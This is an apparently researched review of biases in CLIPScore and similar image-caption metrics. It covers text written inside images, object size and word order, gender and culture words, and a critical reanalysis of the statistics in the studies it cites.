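Which offsets cancel also depends on the task. Captioning systems usually describe the same photographs, so an offset that depends only on the image affects them all equally. An offset that depends on the words does not cancel if one system writes "woman" where another writes "person". Image generators usually get the same prompts, so an offset that depends only on the text cancels, but one that depends on the image can remain if they show different people for a prompt like "a doctor". An offset tied to a combination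 of image and text, such as men's faces with words about crime, can remain in both tasks.

A fixed pass mark causes a different problem, because each item's score is compared with the mark separately and an offset doesn't cancel out. Suppose the cosines of correct pairs follow a bell curve with an average of 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.03, and a filter rejects everything below 0.28. It will reject 16% of the correct pairs. For a group with an offset of −0.02, the average drops to 0.29 and the filter rejects 37%, more than twice the share. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2023) gives 0.28 as the cut-off for LAION-2B, whose builders scored each pair with OpenAI's CLIP.

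The "group" in this model can be people, but it can also be a region, a language, a familiar look or all the pictures that have writing in them. On familiar looks, *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) argues that metrics may overrate generators that make typical but wrong images.

### Words written in the image

Many pictures on the web contain writing, such as book covers and advertisements, and their captions often repeat it. Lin and colleagues ran text-recognition software on almost 2 billion images from LAION-2B and found writing in 54.6% of them. About 60% of the captions for those images repeated at least one of the written words exactly. During training, CLIP can therefore match many images to their captions by recognising words, without recognising anything else in the picture.

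To measure how the writing affected scores, the researchers painted over it and recomputed the similarity with OpenAI's CLIP. As a control, they took the outlines of writing from other images and painted over areas of those shapes in random places.

| Version of the images with writing | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.3358 |
| Random areas painted over | 0.3260 |
| All writing painted over | 0.2974 |
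| Only words that also occur in the caption painted over | 0.2993 |

Removing the writing lowered the mean by 0.029 more than the control did, a difference larger than the offset in the invented example. Removing only the words shared with the caption had almost the same effect as removing all of them, so whether the words match the caption seems to matter more than whether there is writing at all.

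Not all of this difference is error. If a caption gives the title of a book and the cover shows that title, the match is correct. The drop is also probably larger in this sample than it would be for unfiltered web images, because a pair had to score at least 0.28 to enter LAION-2B, and the writing helped some pairs reach that score.

Lin and colleagues then tested for cause by changing the training data and retraining. The research on gender bias has no such test. They trained small CLIP models on 3 million image-caption pairs each. Accuracy on ImageNet was 13.1% with a random sample, 16.2% with only images free of writing, and 5.2% with only images containing writing. When the images contained writing but the captions repeated none of it, accuracy was 13.2%, about the same as with the random sample, so captions that repeat the writing caused most of the drop. The models trained on images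 with writing were also better than the random-sample models at matching a word to a plain picture of that word.

CLIP's bias toward writing in images can grow when one CLIP model filters the training data for another. OpenAI's CLIP gave pictures of single words an average similarity of 0.317 to the same words. An open model trained on LAION-2B, which OpenAI's CLIP had filtered, gave them 0.368. A model trained on 107 million image-caption pairs with no detected writing in the images gave them only 0.163, but it was less accurate on ImageNet than the other two, which had far more training data.

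Such an offset affected a ranking in research on scientific figures. In *TikZero*, Belouadi, Ilg and colleagues (2025) compared systems that write drawing code from a caption. They scored the results with a version of CLIPScore that uses SigLIP as its encoder and multiplied the scores by 100. AutomaTikZ v2 scored 15.8, and a version of TikZero scored 10.6. After the researchers redacted the text in the figures, AutomaTikZ v2 fell to 8.0 and TikZero to 8.2. They concluded that AutomaTikZ v2 had led mainly because it copied more words from the caption into the figure.

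The two systems are practically tied after redaction, which shows that the large lead disappeared but not that TikZero was better. Redaction also removes credit for correct labels, which are part of a good figure. But 5 points is far more than most papers claim as progress, and a reader who saw only the first score would have attributed it to better drawing. *AutomaTikZ* (2023), which describes the first version of that system, had already warned about this risk when evaluating images with a lot of text.

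Misleading words in a picture can also override what it shows. *SCAM* (2025) introduced photographs of objects beside a handwritten note naming something else, along with matching photographs without the misleading word. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) reports that 99 vision-language models lost 26% of their accuracy on average in this test. Researchers were still working on the problem in November 2026, when *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* looked for the parts of CLIP's image encoder that respond to writing and switched them off.

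### Large objects and objects named first

When a picture or a caption contains several objects, its single embedding does not represent them equally. Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP Under the Microscope*, tested this with computer-rendered images of two to five everyday objects, one of them larger than the rest. For each caption, such as "pizza and apple and desk", they checked which single-object text had the most similar embedding. They compared each image with pictures of single objects in the same way. If the embeddings favored no object, each of four objects would be the closest match 25% of the time.

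In another test, each model received a picture with a correct caption and a wrong one, which named an object not in the picture. In the favourable version, the correct caption began with the largest object and the wrong one began with the absent object. In the unfavourable version, these objects came last in their captions. Guessing would pick the correct caption 50% of the time.

| Model | First-named object closest, % | Largest object closest, % | Accuracy, favourable order, % | Accuracy, unfavourable order, % |
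|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 50.3 | 65.2 | 99.6 | 52.2 |
| CLIP trained on DataComp, a public web collection | 71.1 | 85.2 | 99.99 | 67.5 |
| SigLIP | 58.1 | 77.7 | 99.5 | 72.4 |

Changing only the word order reduced the accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP from almost perfect to near chance. SigLIP's accuracy fell less, by 27 points. The strength of a model's preference did not predict the size of its error, since the DataComp model had the strongest preferences but did better than OpenAI's CLIP in the unfavourable order.

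OpenAI's CLIP had weaker preferences on real photographs from COCO, at 35% for the first-named object and 43% for the largest. Its accuracy still fell from 63.5% to 26.4%, far below chance. The wording may explain part of that fall. In one example from the unfavourable version, the correct caption is the awkward "Looking out the side of a car door window is an adorable dog", while the wrong caption is an ordinary sentence.

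Abbasi and colleagues trace both biases to training. The image encoder divides a picture into small patches, and a large object fills more of them and receives more of the encoder's attention. In a sample of 200,000 image-caption pairs from LAION, captions also tended to mention the largest object early. The researchers suggest that the bias passes from images to text as training aligns the two. They found that the text bias grew steadily as a model trained on more LAION data, and that two encoders trained only on text did not favour the first object in the same way. This is good evidence that training on image-text pairs matters, but they did not retrain a model on reordered captions to confirm the cause.

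These biases make CLIPScore depend partly on a caption's style. A captioner that starts with the biggest thing in the picture can outscore one that starts with a small but important detail, even if both are right. In *An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics*, Ahmadi and Agrawal (2023) found that CLIPScore rose when a caption mentioned larger objects, or more of the objects in the image. This may be one reason the long descriptions from Llama 3.2 averaged a higher CLIPScore than human captions in the comparison by Sarto and colleagues.

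CLIP also has to represent all the objects in a crowded picture with one vector. According to *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025), an image moves further from the label of any one object as more objects appear in it. With more than six to eight objects, the image is about as close to the label as random noise is. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) still finds that CLIP recognises the most prominent object first and blends its surroundings into it. Abbasi and colleagues did not test SigLIP 2, so their results don't show whether the newest encoders are also biased towards large and first-named objects.

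### Word order and small errors

An offset shifts a score that otherwise tracks how well a caption matches an image, but when captions differ only in word order, CLIP's score often barely tracks the match. In *Common Data Properties Limit Object-Attribute Binding in CLIP*, Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox give the example of "a yellow submarine and a blue bus" and "a blue submarine and a yellow bus". CLIP fails to identify which of the two an image shows, because both captions contain the same words. Researchers call this treating text as a bag of words.

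*SelfEval* (Rambhatla and Misra, 2023) measured how often a large version of CLIP picked the correct caption for an image. It did well on colours (85.2%, where guessing gives 25%) and shapes (91.1%, against 33%). It was much weaker on spatial relations (40.5%, against 25%) and barely beat guessing at matching attributes to objects (55.4%, against 50%). When the wrong captions were scrambled versions of the correct one, it reached 51%, against 20% for guessing, so it is somewhat sensitive to word order.

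CLIP's embeddings do contain information about which attributes belong to which object. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) trained simple classifiers to recover each object's attributes from one embedding at a time. For text, accuracy stayed above 80% regardless of the number of objects. For images, it fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many. Much of CLIP's failure to match attributes to objects therefore arises when it compares an image with a text, the step CLIPScore relies on.

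*How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) confirms that CLIP still has this weakness. The paper also describes small models, trained from scratch, that learned to match attributes to objects correctly, even in new combinations, once their training data covered enough combinations. So the two-encoder design does not make the error inevitable, but these models were trained for controlled experiments and are not a replacement for CLIP.

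The weakness affects ordinary captions too. Ahmadi and Agrawal took questions about photographs and turned each question's right answer and a model's wrong answer into two similar captions. CLIPScore failed to rank the correct caption higher in 46.3% of 38,383 such pairs. People failed on 15.4% of a sample of 2,000 pairs. Faulty captions may have caused some of the failures, since annotators found faults in about 13% of those they checked, but this cannot explain the gap between CLIPScore and people.

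How much an error changed the score depended heavily on the type of error. After the researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, captions answering "what animal" questions averaged 0.544 when correct and 0.436 when wrong. For "how many" questions, the wrong captions averaged slightly higher, at 0.475 against 0.468. When an error barely changes the score, even a very small offset is enough to determine which caption scores higher.

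### Long captions

CLIP's text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A program that scores a longer caption has to cut it, so a mistake in the part it removes can't affect the score. Two captioners may therefore get similar scores based on their opening sentences, even if only one is accurate to the end.

Some details in a caption that fits can still have little effect on the score. *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees* (2025) found that CLIP depends mainly on an object's overall label and makes little use of added descriptions such as "fluffy tails" or "blue eyes". An object's position in the caption also affects its weight. Abbasi and colleagues repeated their caption test with a long, ornate sentence and report that the preference for early objects persisted, but the first object did not always have the most weight. With three everyday objects,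 the large version of OpenAI's CLIP matched the caption most closely to the first in 43% of cases and to the second in 37%. With three geometric shapes, it matched the caption most closely to the second in 40% of cases and to the first in 24%.

Encoders that accept longer text solve only the problem of text being cut off. *FontUse* (2026), a study of generated lettering, reports that one such encoder, Long-CLIP, gave a clearer measure than CLIP of how well lettering matched descriptions of its style and use. The researchers still had to train Long-CLIP further on 30,000 examples, because it had learned from general images.

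### Generators that share the metric's encoder

An offset can also apply to all of one system's scores. Many image generators use a text encoder from CLIP to turn the prompt into numbers that guide the picture. If the metric uses the same CLIP model, the generator may have an advantage unrelated to how well it follows the prompt.

Rambhatla and Misra compared two versions of an image generator, one using the text encoder of OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 and the other using that of the larger OpenCLIP ViT-H/14. On all three sets of prompts they tried, each CLIP model gave the higher score to the version that used its own text encoder. They hypothesize that the pictures retain some trace of the encoder that guided them, which raises their score when the same model calculates the score.

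The reversal shows that the choice of CLIP model can determine the ranking, but other explanations are possible. A generator and a metric that share an encoder also share its weaknesses. If the encoder doesn't capture which colour belongs to which object, the generator may mix the colours up and the metric may not penalise the mistake. A cleaner test would be to train generators that differ only in their text encoder, score each with every encoder and compare the scores with people's judgements.

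Other results in the same paper suggest that any advantage is limited. Rambhatla and Misra compared generators guided by CLIP with generators guided by T5, an encoder trained only on text. CLIPScore ranked the T5 generator higher in 7 of 10 comparisons, and people did so in 9. In the two comparisons where they differed, CLIPScore ranked the CLIP generator higher. That fits the hypothesis, but two cases are too few to establish it.

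### Diagrams

Diagrams in research papers combine several of these problems. They contain many words and objects, and their meaning depends on which boxes the arrows connect. In *DiagramEval*, Liang and You (2025) had three large language models draw diagrams for 361 computer-vision papers and compared the results with the originals. They built one measure to check whether the right text elements are present and another to check whether the right elements are connected. They also computed two versions of CLIPScore with SigLIP. The text version compares the new diagram with a written description of the original's layout, and the image version compares it with the original.

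Two researchers then judged, for 50 of the diagrams, whether the new version expressed the same logic as the original. The correlation with their judgements was 0.43 for the measure of text elements, 0.41 for the measure of connections, 0.11 for the text version of CLIPScore and 0.08 for the image version. These figures are imprecise because they come from only 50 diagrams, all from one model. The 95% range runs from about −0.18 to 0.37 for the text version of CLIPScore and from 0.17 to 0.63 for the measure of text elements. Because these ranges overlap, the sample is too small to show how much better the new measures are, but it gives no evidence that CLIPScore reflects the logic of a diagram.

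Two diagrams show how CLIPScore can go wrong. One contained all the text in the layout description but had no clear flow from one element to the next. Its CLIPScore was 1.0, but it scored zero for its connections. The other had correct connections between all its matched elements but used a different layout and different icons, and its CLIPScore was 0.26.

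## Does CLIPScore misjudge captions about women and men?

Swapping "woman" for "man" can make a correct caption wrong. This lets researchers count how often a metric scores the wrong caption higher, rather than just measure which words CLIP associates with women or men. The main study of this kind, from 2023, found that CLIPScore's accuracy differs between pictures of women and pictures of men for about half of the professions, activities and objects it covered. The effects on captioning models were much smaller.

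### Gender bias in text-only metrics

A year earlier, two research groups had found gender bias in metrics that compare only texts. CIDEr and some other metrics of this kind measure word overlap, but newer ones use a language model to measure how close a candidate text is in meaning to a reference text.

*BERTScore is Unfair* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2022) tested metrics on pairs of candidate sentences that differed only in a pronoun, with each metric's scores rescaled to run from 0 to 100 on the paper's data. In one reference sentence, a carpenter made a desk for a clerk "because the clerk needed a desk". BERTScore, which compares embeddings from a language model, gave 70.1 to the candidate with "she needed a desk" and 38.9 to the one with "he", although the reference doesn't reveal the clerk's gender.

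Over 396 such pairs, the average gap was between 7 and 21 points for five metrics built on language models and below 1.3 points for five word-overlap metrics. This average ignores the direction of each gap, so it shows that the pronoun affects the score but not how often the stereotypical version scores higher. The language model seems to be an important source of the gap. When the researchers replaced the model in one version of BERTScore with one trained on text with many gendered words swapped, the gap fell from 4.39 to 2.09, while the metric's correlation with human ratings of translations barely changed (0.796 and 0.794).

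A test on real image captions did find higher scores for captions about men. In *Social Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, Gao and Wan (2022) took 340 Flickr8k captions that mentioned men and whose references mentioned no gender, and rewrote them to mention women. BLEURT, a metric trained to predict human ratings, scored the male version higher in at least 90% of pairs, though the average difference was small (0.339 for the male versions and 0.325 for the female ones). Because all the original captions were about men, part of the preference could be for the original wording. A test starting from captions about women would have checked this.

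*Watching the Watchers* (Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues, 2024) later found a similar pattern in metrics that judge a translation without a reference. It tested 11 of them on translations from English into eight languages. English nouns such as "academic" don't show gender, but an Italian translation usually needs a masculine or feminine form. When the English left the gender open, most metrics scored the masculine version higher, and most also scored gender-neutral wording below gendered wording. When the English made the gender clear, ten of the 11 made more mistakes about women than about men. The ratio was 1.81 for xCOMET XL and 1.15 for GPT-4o.

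Better average accuracy did not always help women. Giving the metric CometKiwi 22 the preceding sentence in translation, instead of the original English, cut its errors from 28% to 19%, but it then made 6.7 times as many errors about women as about men. *FairQE* (2026) still found the preference for masculine forms in most of the language pairs it examined.

### How the test of CLIPScore worked

Unlike these metrics, CLIPScore can compare the caption with a picture of the person. To test whether this is enough to judge captions about women and men correctly, Qiu and colleagues collected 92,049 images covering 88 professions, 52 activities and 39 objects. They searched the web for phrases such as "a woman who is reading", aiming for 250 images per gender and concept, and added pictures from two existing collections.

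Two annotators removed pictures that did not fit the search phrase. They agreed closely on 100 images that both checked (Cohen's kappa of 0.917), and then one person checked each remaining image. The labels record whether someone looks like a man or a woman, so the study does not cover people who are neither, and it does not show how the people pictured identify.

Each image has a good caption with the right gender and a bad one with the wrong gender, such as "a woman who is a dentist" and "a man who is a dentist" for a photograph of a female dentist. The study compares the pairwise accuracy for women and men within each concept. For example, if CLIPScore scores the good caption higher for 150 of 200 images of female plumbers and 190 of 200 images of male plumbers, its accuracy is 75% for women and 95% for men.

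Qiu and colleagues used bootstrap resampling to check whether such a gap could be due to chance. This method repeatedly draws a new sample from the same images, allowing repeats, and recalculates the gap each time. If the gap is almost always in the same direction, chance is an unlikely explanation. The researchers called a concept biased when the gap was significant at p < 0.05.

### Which concepts were biased

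More than half of the concepts in every category met this definition.

| Category | Biased concepts, % | Examples with higher accuracy for women | Examples with higher accuracy for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professions | 51.8 | makeup artist, secretary, surgeon, soldier | miner, plumber, engineer, chef |
| Activities | 61.5 | washing, baking, driving, lifting | fishing, praying, hugging, begging |
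| Objects | 51.3 | necklace, purse, gun, cigar | basketball, whiskey, tie, perfume |

Chance would produce about 9 significant results among 179 concepts, far fewer than the study found. Some concepts had very unequal numbers of images. "Mechanic", for example, had 40 images of women and 620 of men. Removing 15 such concepts lowered the average across the three categories from 54.9% to 50.9%, so the imbalance does not explain the result.

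Many of the gaps follow stereotypes. For one male nurse, the correct caption scored 0.670 and the wrong one 0.712. For one female chef, the correct caption scored 0.611 and the wrong one 0.629. But CLIPScore was also more accurate for women with "soldier", "surgeon" and "gun", and for men with "perfume". The paper's full list has 69 concepts with higher accuracy for women and 32 with higher accuracy for men. (These totals do not exactly match the published percentages, but the difference is too small to affect the overall picture.)

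CLIPScore therefore does not always favour men, or always favour the gender that fits a stereotype. One possible reason, which Qiu and colleagues did not test, is that web authors mention gender more often when they find it surprising. If they write "female soldier" for a woman but only "soldier" for a man, CLIP may learn a strong link between "woman" and pictures of soldiers.

Some of the accuracy gaps may come from the photographs rather than from CLIP's associations. The annotators checked that each picture fitted its caption, but the study did not match the pictures of men and women for clothing, pose or visibility. If the women in the mining photographs wear masks more often than the men, for example, their gender is harder to see, and accuracy for women will fall even if CLIP has no preference for either caption.

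The figure of about half is also the share of concepts with a reliable gap, and doesn't measure how large the gaps are. With around 200 images per gender, a fairly modest difference can be statistically significant. The test used only one CLIP model and one set of caption templates, which produced captions that few captioning systems would write, such as "a man who is an editor".

### Could CLIPScore recognise a less biased captioner?

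Qiu and colleagues next examined how the bias affects CLIPScore's comparisons of captioning systems. They used FIBER, a captioning model that gave the wrong gender in 6.3% of its captions for their images. They created a less biased competitor by correcting those mistakes with a simple rule that swapped "man" and "woman". A useful metric should score the corrected captions higher.

| | Mean CLIPScore × 100, original | Mean CLIPScore × 100, corrected | Original preferred, % |
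|---|---|---|---|
| Professions | 65.3 | 65.4 | 54.8 |
| Activities | 67.4 | 66.8 | 55.9 |
| Objects | 65.4 | 67.8 | 39.7 |
| All | 66.2 | 66.2 | 53.7 |

Captions with the correct and the wrong gender had the same average CLIPScore, and the wrong caption scored higher slightly more often than the correct one. CLIPScore did better on objects, where the corrected caption scored higher in 60.3% of cases.

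The 53.7% probably refers only to captions that the rule changed, because an unchanged caption would tie with itself and the percentages for the two versions add up to 100. If so, CLIPScore was close to guessing on the captions where gender was wrong. But FIBER had already got gender wrong on these pictures, and many may show the person's gender unclearly, so the result does not mean that CLIPScore is close to guessing on gender in general.

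On COCO, the original captions had an average CLIPScore of 76.3 and the corrected ones 76.2. CIDEr, the word-overlap metric, rose from 132.2 to 147.0 on the same captions because COCO's human-written references usually mention the right gender.

### Training a captioner with CLIPScore as the reward

A biased metric could do more harm if developers train a captioner to score well on it. Qiu and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that receive a high reward. FIBER produced five captions for each image, CLIPScore rated them, and training gave more weight to the higher-scoring ones.

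On the researchers' own images, the average CLIPScore rose from 69.7 to 72.7, and the share of captions with the wrong gender rose from 6.3% to 6.8%. This increase of five errors per 1,000 captions is statistically significant, as the confidence intervals (6.07–6.52% and 6.58–7.03%) do not overlap. FIBER's error rates differed significantly between women and men for 61.3% of concepts, up from 58.6%.

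The researchers repeated the training on COCO with three different rewards.

| Reward | CLIPScore × 100 | CIDEr | Wrong gender, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 75.4 | 128.6 | 1.4 |
| CLIPScore | 77.6 | 130.9 | 1.6 |
| CIDEr | 75.3 | 142.2 | 1.2 |
| CLIPScore + CIDEr | 76.6 | 143.4 | 1.3 |

The evidence for harm is weak here. Qiu and colleagues call the rise from 1.4% to 1.6% significant in their text but do not mark it as such in their table. The confidence intervals, 0.92–1.88% and 1.12–2.08%, mostly overlap. Their width suggests a sample of about 2,300 images, so the rise would amount to about five captions. All four error rates fall within the first interval, so the apparent benefit of CIDEr is uncertain too.

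The experiment on the researchers' own images is better evidence, but it leaves the cause uncertain. The intervals account for variation in the error rate between samples of images, but not between training runs. The paper also does not report whether the new errors involved the concepts and genders for which CLIPScore was biased. If they did, that would be much stronger evidence that the captioner had learned the metric's bias rather than just become slightly worse at recognising gender.

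### Does adding CIDEr solve the problem?

As a remedy, Qiu and colleagues propose adding the two scores together:

hybrid score = CLIPScore + CIDEr.

By their definition, none of the concepts was biased under the hybrid score. The hybrid score also agreed slightly better with human ratings on Flickr8K-Expert, with a Kendall's τ of 53.8 compared with 51.5 for CLIPScore alone. Adding SPICE to CLIPScore instead of CIDEr raised τ to 55.1.

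The first result, the perfect record of all five word-overlap metrics in the study, follows almost automatically from the design of the test. The reference for a female dentist is "a photo of a woman who is a dentist". The good caption shares the word "woman" with it and the bad caption does not, so a word-overlap metric will always score the good one higher, without using any information from the picture.

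The hybrid score inherits this record because CIDEr dominates the sum. The figures for the male nurse show by how much.

| | Correct caption | Wrong caption | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.670 | 0.712 | −0.042 |
| CIDEr | 7.004 | 2.998 | +4.006 |
| Hybrid score | 7.674 | 3.710 | +3.964 |

CIDEr scores the correct caption higher, by a margin about 95 times as large as the margin by which CLIPScore favors the wrong one. CLIPScore is as biased as before, but its margin is now too small relative to CIDEr's to affect which caption is chosen.

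The remedy could fail with other references. If the reference uses "man" for a picture of a woman, CIDEr will raise the score of the incorrect caption. If it uses "person", CIDEr may score both captions the same, so that CLIPScore alone determines which one ranks higher. When the references were neutral, BLEU, another word-overlap metric, gave identical scores to the male and female versions in every pair of captions that Gao and Wan rewrote. The test by Qiu and colleagues would even count such ties as an absence of bias, since accuracy would be zero for both genders.

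The hybrid score is therefore useful when reliable human captions exist, as they do for COCO, where they usually mention gender. But people adopted CLIPScore largely to avoid collecting such captions, and the hybrid score requires them. These references may also explain why the hybrid score agrees better with human ratings, since RefCLIPScore, which uses them differently, achieved a similar 53.0 on the same test.

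### What later studies add

When a caption mentions an occupation but no gender, CLIP's bias can favour pictures of one gender over the other. *Bias Begets Bias* (2024) scored one set of pictures of medical professionals against two prompts. Pictures of men scored 0.02 higher than pictures of women for "doctor" and 0.061 lower for "nurse". Better pictures of men could not explain both results, because both prompts used the same pictures. Differences in clothing or equipment between the men and women could still have contributed.

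Captions that avoid gender may also be at a disadvantage. Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used five caption metrics to compare neutral captions for COCO pictures with versions containing gender words. CLIPScore and a similar metric, PAC-S, scored captions with "male" highest, followed by "female" and then neutral wording. Metrics trained to judge captions showed smaller differences in the same direction. The results combine pictures of women and men, so "male" may have scored higher partly because more of the pictures showed men. If the low score for neutral wording holds more widely, a captioning system would lose points for writing "person" when gender is unclear.

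*Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias* (2025) used CLIP's encoders to compare pictures of women and men with descriptions of 200 occupations and 120 activities. It tested four CLIP models, two of them with an older type of image encoder, and averaged several wordings of each description so that the results would depend less on the template. The associations it measured don't establish that CLIPScore misjudges captions, because a model can place "plumber" closer to men and still score the correct caption higher for every female plumber.

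The closest recent follow-up studies the models that write captions, not the encoders that score the captions. In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) showed six newer models a few captioned pictures of only men, only women or a mixture, then asked them to describe a new picture. The researchers subtracted the rate of gender errors for women from the rate for men, so a negative number means a higher error rate for women.

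With no examples, the difference on COCO ranged from −1.69 to 0.19 percentage points across the six models, so they treated women and men fairly evenly on this task. Captions that did not mention gender counted as correct. Adding examples could shift the balance, as it did for Phi-3.5-vision.

| Examples shown to Phi-3.5-vision | Difference in gender errors, men minus women | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|
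| None | −0.09 | 33.13 |
| Eight of men | −1.88 | 32.00 |
| Eight of women | 2.14 | 31.73 |

The difference in errors changed by 4 points between the last two rows, while CLIPScore changed by only 0.27. When the model, dataset and number of examples stayed the same, the choice of examples changed CLIPScore by at most 0.67. Xiang and colleagues conclude that caption quality metrics cannot replace a measure of gender bias.

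This conclusion is sound, but the stable scores are not evidence that CLIPScore is biased, because even an unbiased metric would hardly move if only a few captions changed. In the nurse example, changing the gender word shifted the score by 0.042, or about 1.7 points if the cosine is multiplied by 100. If 2% of captions changed by that amount in the same direction, the average would move by only 0.03 points. To find out whether a captioner misgenders people, researchers need to count those errors separately for women and men.

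Nobody appears to have repeated the test by Qiu and colleagues on SigLIP 2 or another recent encoder. There is some reason to expect SigLIP 2 to do better, because its gender associations are weaker, although it was no better than SigLIP at recognising blond men. Reusing the 2023 images and captions would allow a direct comparison. Ideally, the new test would also include more natural captions and photographs matched for how clearly they show the person.

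## Do scores change when the wording or layout changes but the meaning does not?

If a change to a picture or its caption leaves the caption as accurate as before, the score should barely move. Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested CLIPScore and four other metrics and found that such changes often shifted scores by 4 to 9%. Their evidence that CLIPScore treats some culture words worse than others is fairly strong, but their warning that such shifts could reverse a third of close rankings does not hold for averages over many images.

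### How the test worked

The researchers chose photographs with one dominant object from COCO and two other labelled collections, OpenImages and Objects365. They gave each a simple caption, such as "There is a bed." Then they changed either the picture or the caption and compared the score with the original one. They flipped pictures, rotated them by 10 degrees, or moved the object to another corner of the same background. In captions, they added an adjective, as in "There is an African bed", and used neutral words of similar length, such as "typical" or "plain", for comparison. They report the median of

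change in % = 100 × (new score − original score) / original score.

Two of the metrics, CLIPScore and PAC-S, compare CLIP embeddings. UMIC and FLEUR are models trained to judge captions. The fifth is GPT-5, which graded each caption from 0 to 10 on how well it described the picture.

To check that the changes were harmless, three annotators compared the two versions in each of 480 pairs. A majority found both versions acceptable in 97.3% of pairs and equally good in 96.6%. The check covers the main results only partly, because a third of the pairs tested blurred pictures, which were only a control. Just 80 pairs had upside-down pictures, 40 had moved objects and 40 had culture words. The annotators judged whether the caption fitted the picture, not whether either looked natural.

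### Culture and price words

The table gives the median change on COCO, in percent. The price words described only objects, not people.

| Added word | CLIPScore | FLEUR | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | +1.2 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| European | +0.8 | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| Oceanian | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Russian | −3.5 | −2.7 | −2.7 |
| Arab | −3.8 | −2.9 | −2.8 |
| Asian | −4.0 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| African | −7.0 | −5.2 | −5.4 |
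| cheap | +2.0 | +0.8 | +0.9 |
| expensive | −6.2 | −4.6 | −4.8 |

The metrics agree on the order almost perfectly, and CLIPScore reacts most strongly.

The 7% drop from adding "African" is about as large as the drop from getting a colour wrong, although the comparison is rough because the captions differ. Charles, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *A Diagnostic Framework for Auditing Reference-Free Vision-Language Metrics*, found an average cosine similarity of about 0.23 for captions of this simple form, so 7% is about 0.016. Lee (2025), in *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models*, replaced single words in COCO captions with wrong ones. In one version of OpenAI's CLIP, a wrong object lowered the cosine similarity by 0.037, a wrong colour by 0.015 and a wrong number by 0.004.

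### Is this a penalty for unverifiable words?

A metric could reasonably lower a caption's score for a claim that the picture can't confirm. Agarwal and colleagues argue that this penalty would be about the same for every unverifiable word. A photograph of an ordinary bed supports "American" no better than "African", yet "American" raises CLIPScore slightly and "African" lowers it by 7%. They conclude that the score depends on the particular word.

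The 2025 audit by Charles and colleagues, which shares some authors with the 2026 study, partly supports this. It tested the same seven regions and also found the largest drop in CLIPScore for "African", at 5.5%. But every culture word lowered the score, including "American" and "European". The small rise for those two words in the 2026 study may depend on the neutral caption used for comparison. The disadvantage for "African" appears in both studies. Adding any culture word could lower the score, with a larger drop for some cultures than others.

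Other evidence suggests that CLIP does not consistently penalize unsupported claims, and that an extra claim can raise or lower the score depending on what it is. In *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026) added one plausible but false detail, such as zebras that were not there, to short, correct descriptions of COCO pictures. CLIP gave the correct description the higher score in only 34% of 509 comparisons.

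One weakness in this argument is that the culture words may not be equally hard to verify, since furniture, cars and streets give clues about where a photograph was taken. If most of the photographs show North American or European homes, "American" is a better guess than "African" even when nobody can be sure. Human studies of regional images can test this more directly.

### The positive-negative direction

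To look for a cause, Agarwal and colleagues examined CLIP's text embeddings. They averaged the embeddings of positive words such as "good" and "beautiful", and subtracted the average for negative words such as "bad" and "ugly". The result, v, is a direction in the embedding space that runs from negative to positive. Each adjective's position along it is

s(a) = e(a) · v,

where e(a) is the adjective's embedding and v has length one. Across the seven culture words, the rank correlation between this position and the change in CLIPScore was about 0.70. It rose to 0.78 for phrases such as "African bed". Words that CLIP places closer to the negative end thus tended to lower the score more.

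This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers give p < 0.01 for a correlation of 0.70, but with only seven words the correct value is about 0.1, so chance could easily produce it. They are also inconsistent about the price words, first listing "cheap" among the negative words that lower scores, then placing it slightly above neutral, in line with its higher scores. They also did not test how common each phrase is. "African bed" may score badly because few captions on the web contain it.

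### Natural captions and typical wording

Hardly anyone would write "There is an African bed", so the results might not apply to real captions. To address this, Agarwal and colleagues collected 732 human-written captions that already contained the kinds of adjectives they had tested. Of these, 412 had culture words, 196 had price words, and 124 had words for gender or emotion. They replaced each adjective with a neutral or contrasting one and left the rest of the caption unchanged.

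The same pattern appeared in a weaker form. Captions with "African" scored about 5% below their neutral versions, and those with "American" or "European" scored 0.5 to 1% above. "Cheap" raised scores by 1 to 2%, and "expensive" lowered them by 4 to 6%. The result for "African" is more worrying here than in the artificial captions, because people presumably chose the word to suit the picture. Removing it should have made the caption less informative, but the score went up. The researchers don't report margins of error or how many of the 412 captions contained "African".

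A preference for typical wording is not necessarily a fault, because CLIP learned which texts accompany which pictures, and a search engine can make good use of the fact that some phrases are rare. Agarwal and colleagues accept this but argue that the preference becomes a problem when people who don't know about it use the score to choose or train models. Their argument is convincing for CLIPScore, because its users want to know whether a caption is accurate, not how often people write such captions.

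### Ordinary rephrasing

Rewording that involves no culture or price words has a smaller effect on CLIP's scores. Lee rephrased captions for 40,000 COCO pictures, for example by adding "In this image" or using the passive voice. In OpenAI's models, the cosine similarity changed by 0.008 to 0.009 on average, compared with an average drop of 0.024 to 0.027 when one word was wrong. A rephrasing can therefore change the score more than a wrong number does, but usually not more than a wrong object does.

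SigLIP did much worse in this test. Rephrasing changed the smaller SigLIP models' scores by more than 0.05, and these models scored the correct caption above one with a wrong object less than half the time. SigLIP 2 did better, but its scores still changed by 0.041. These results are hard to reconcile with those of Abbasi and colleagues, in which SigLIP detected a wrong object in 72% of cases even when the word order made this harder. One possible explanation is that the test fed text to SigLIP incorrectly.

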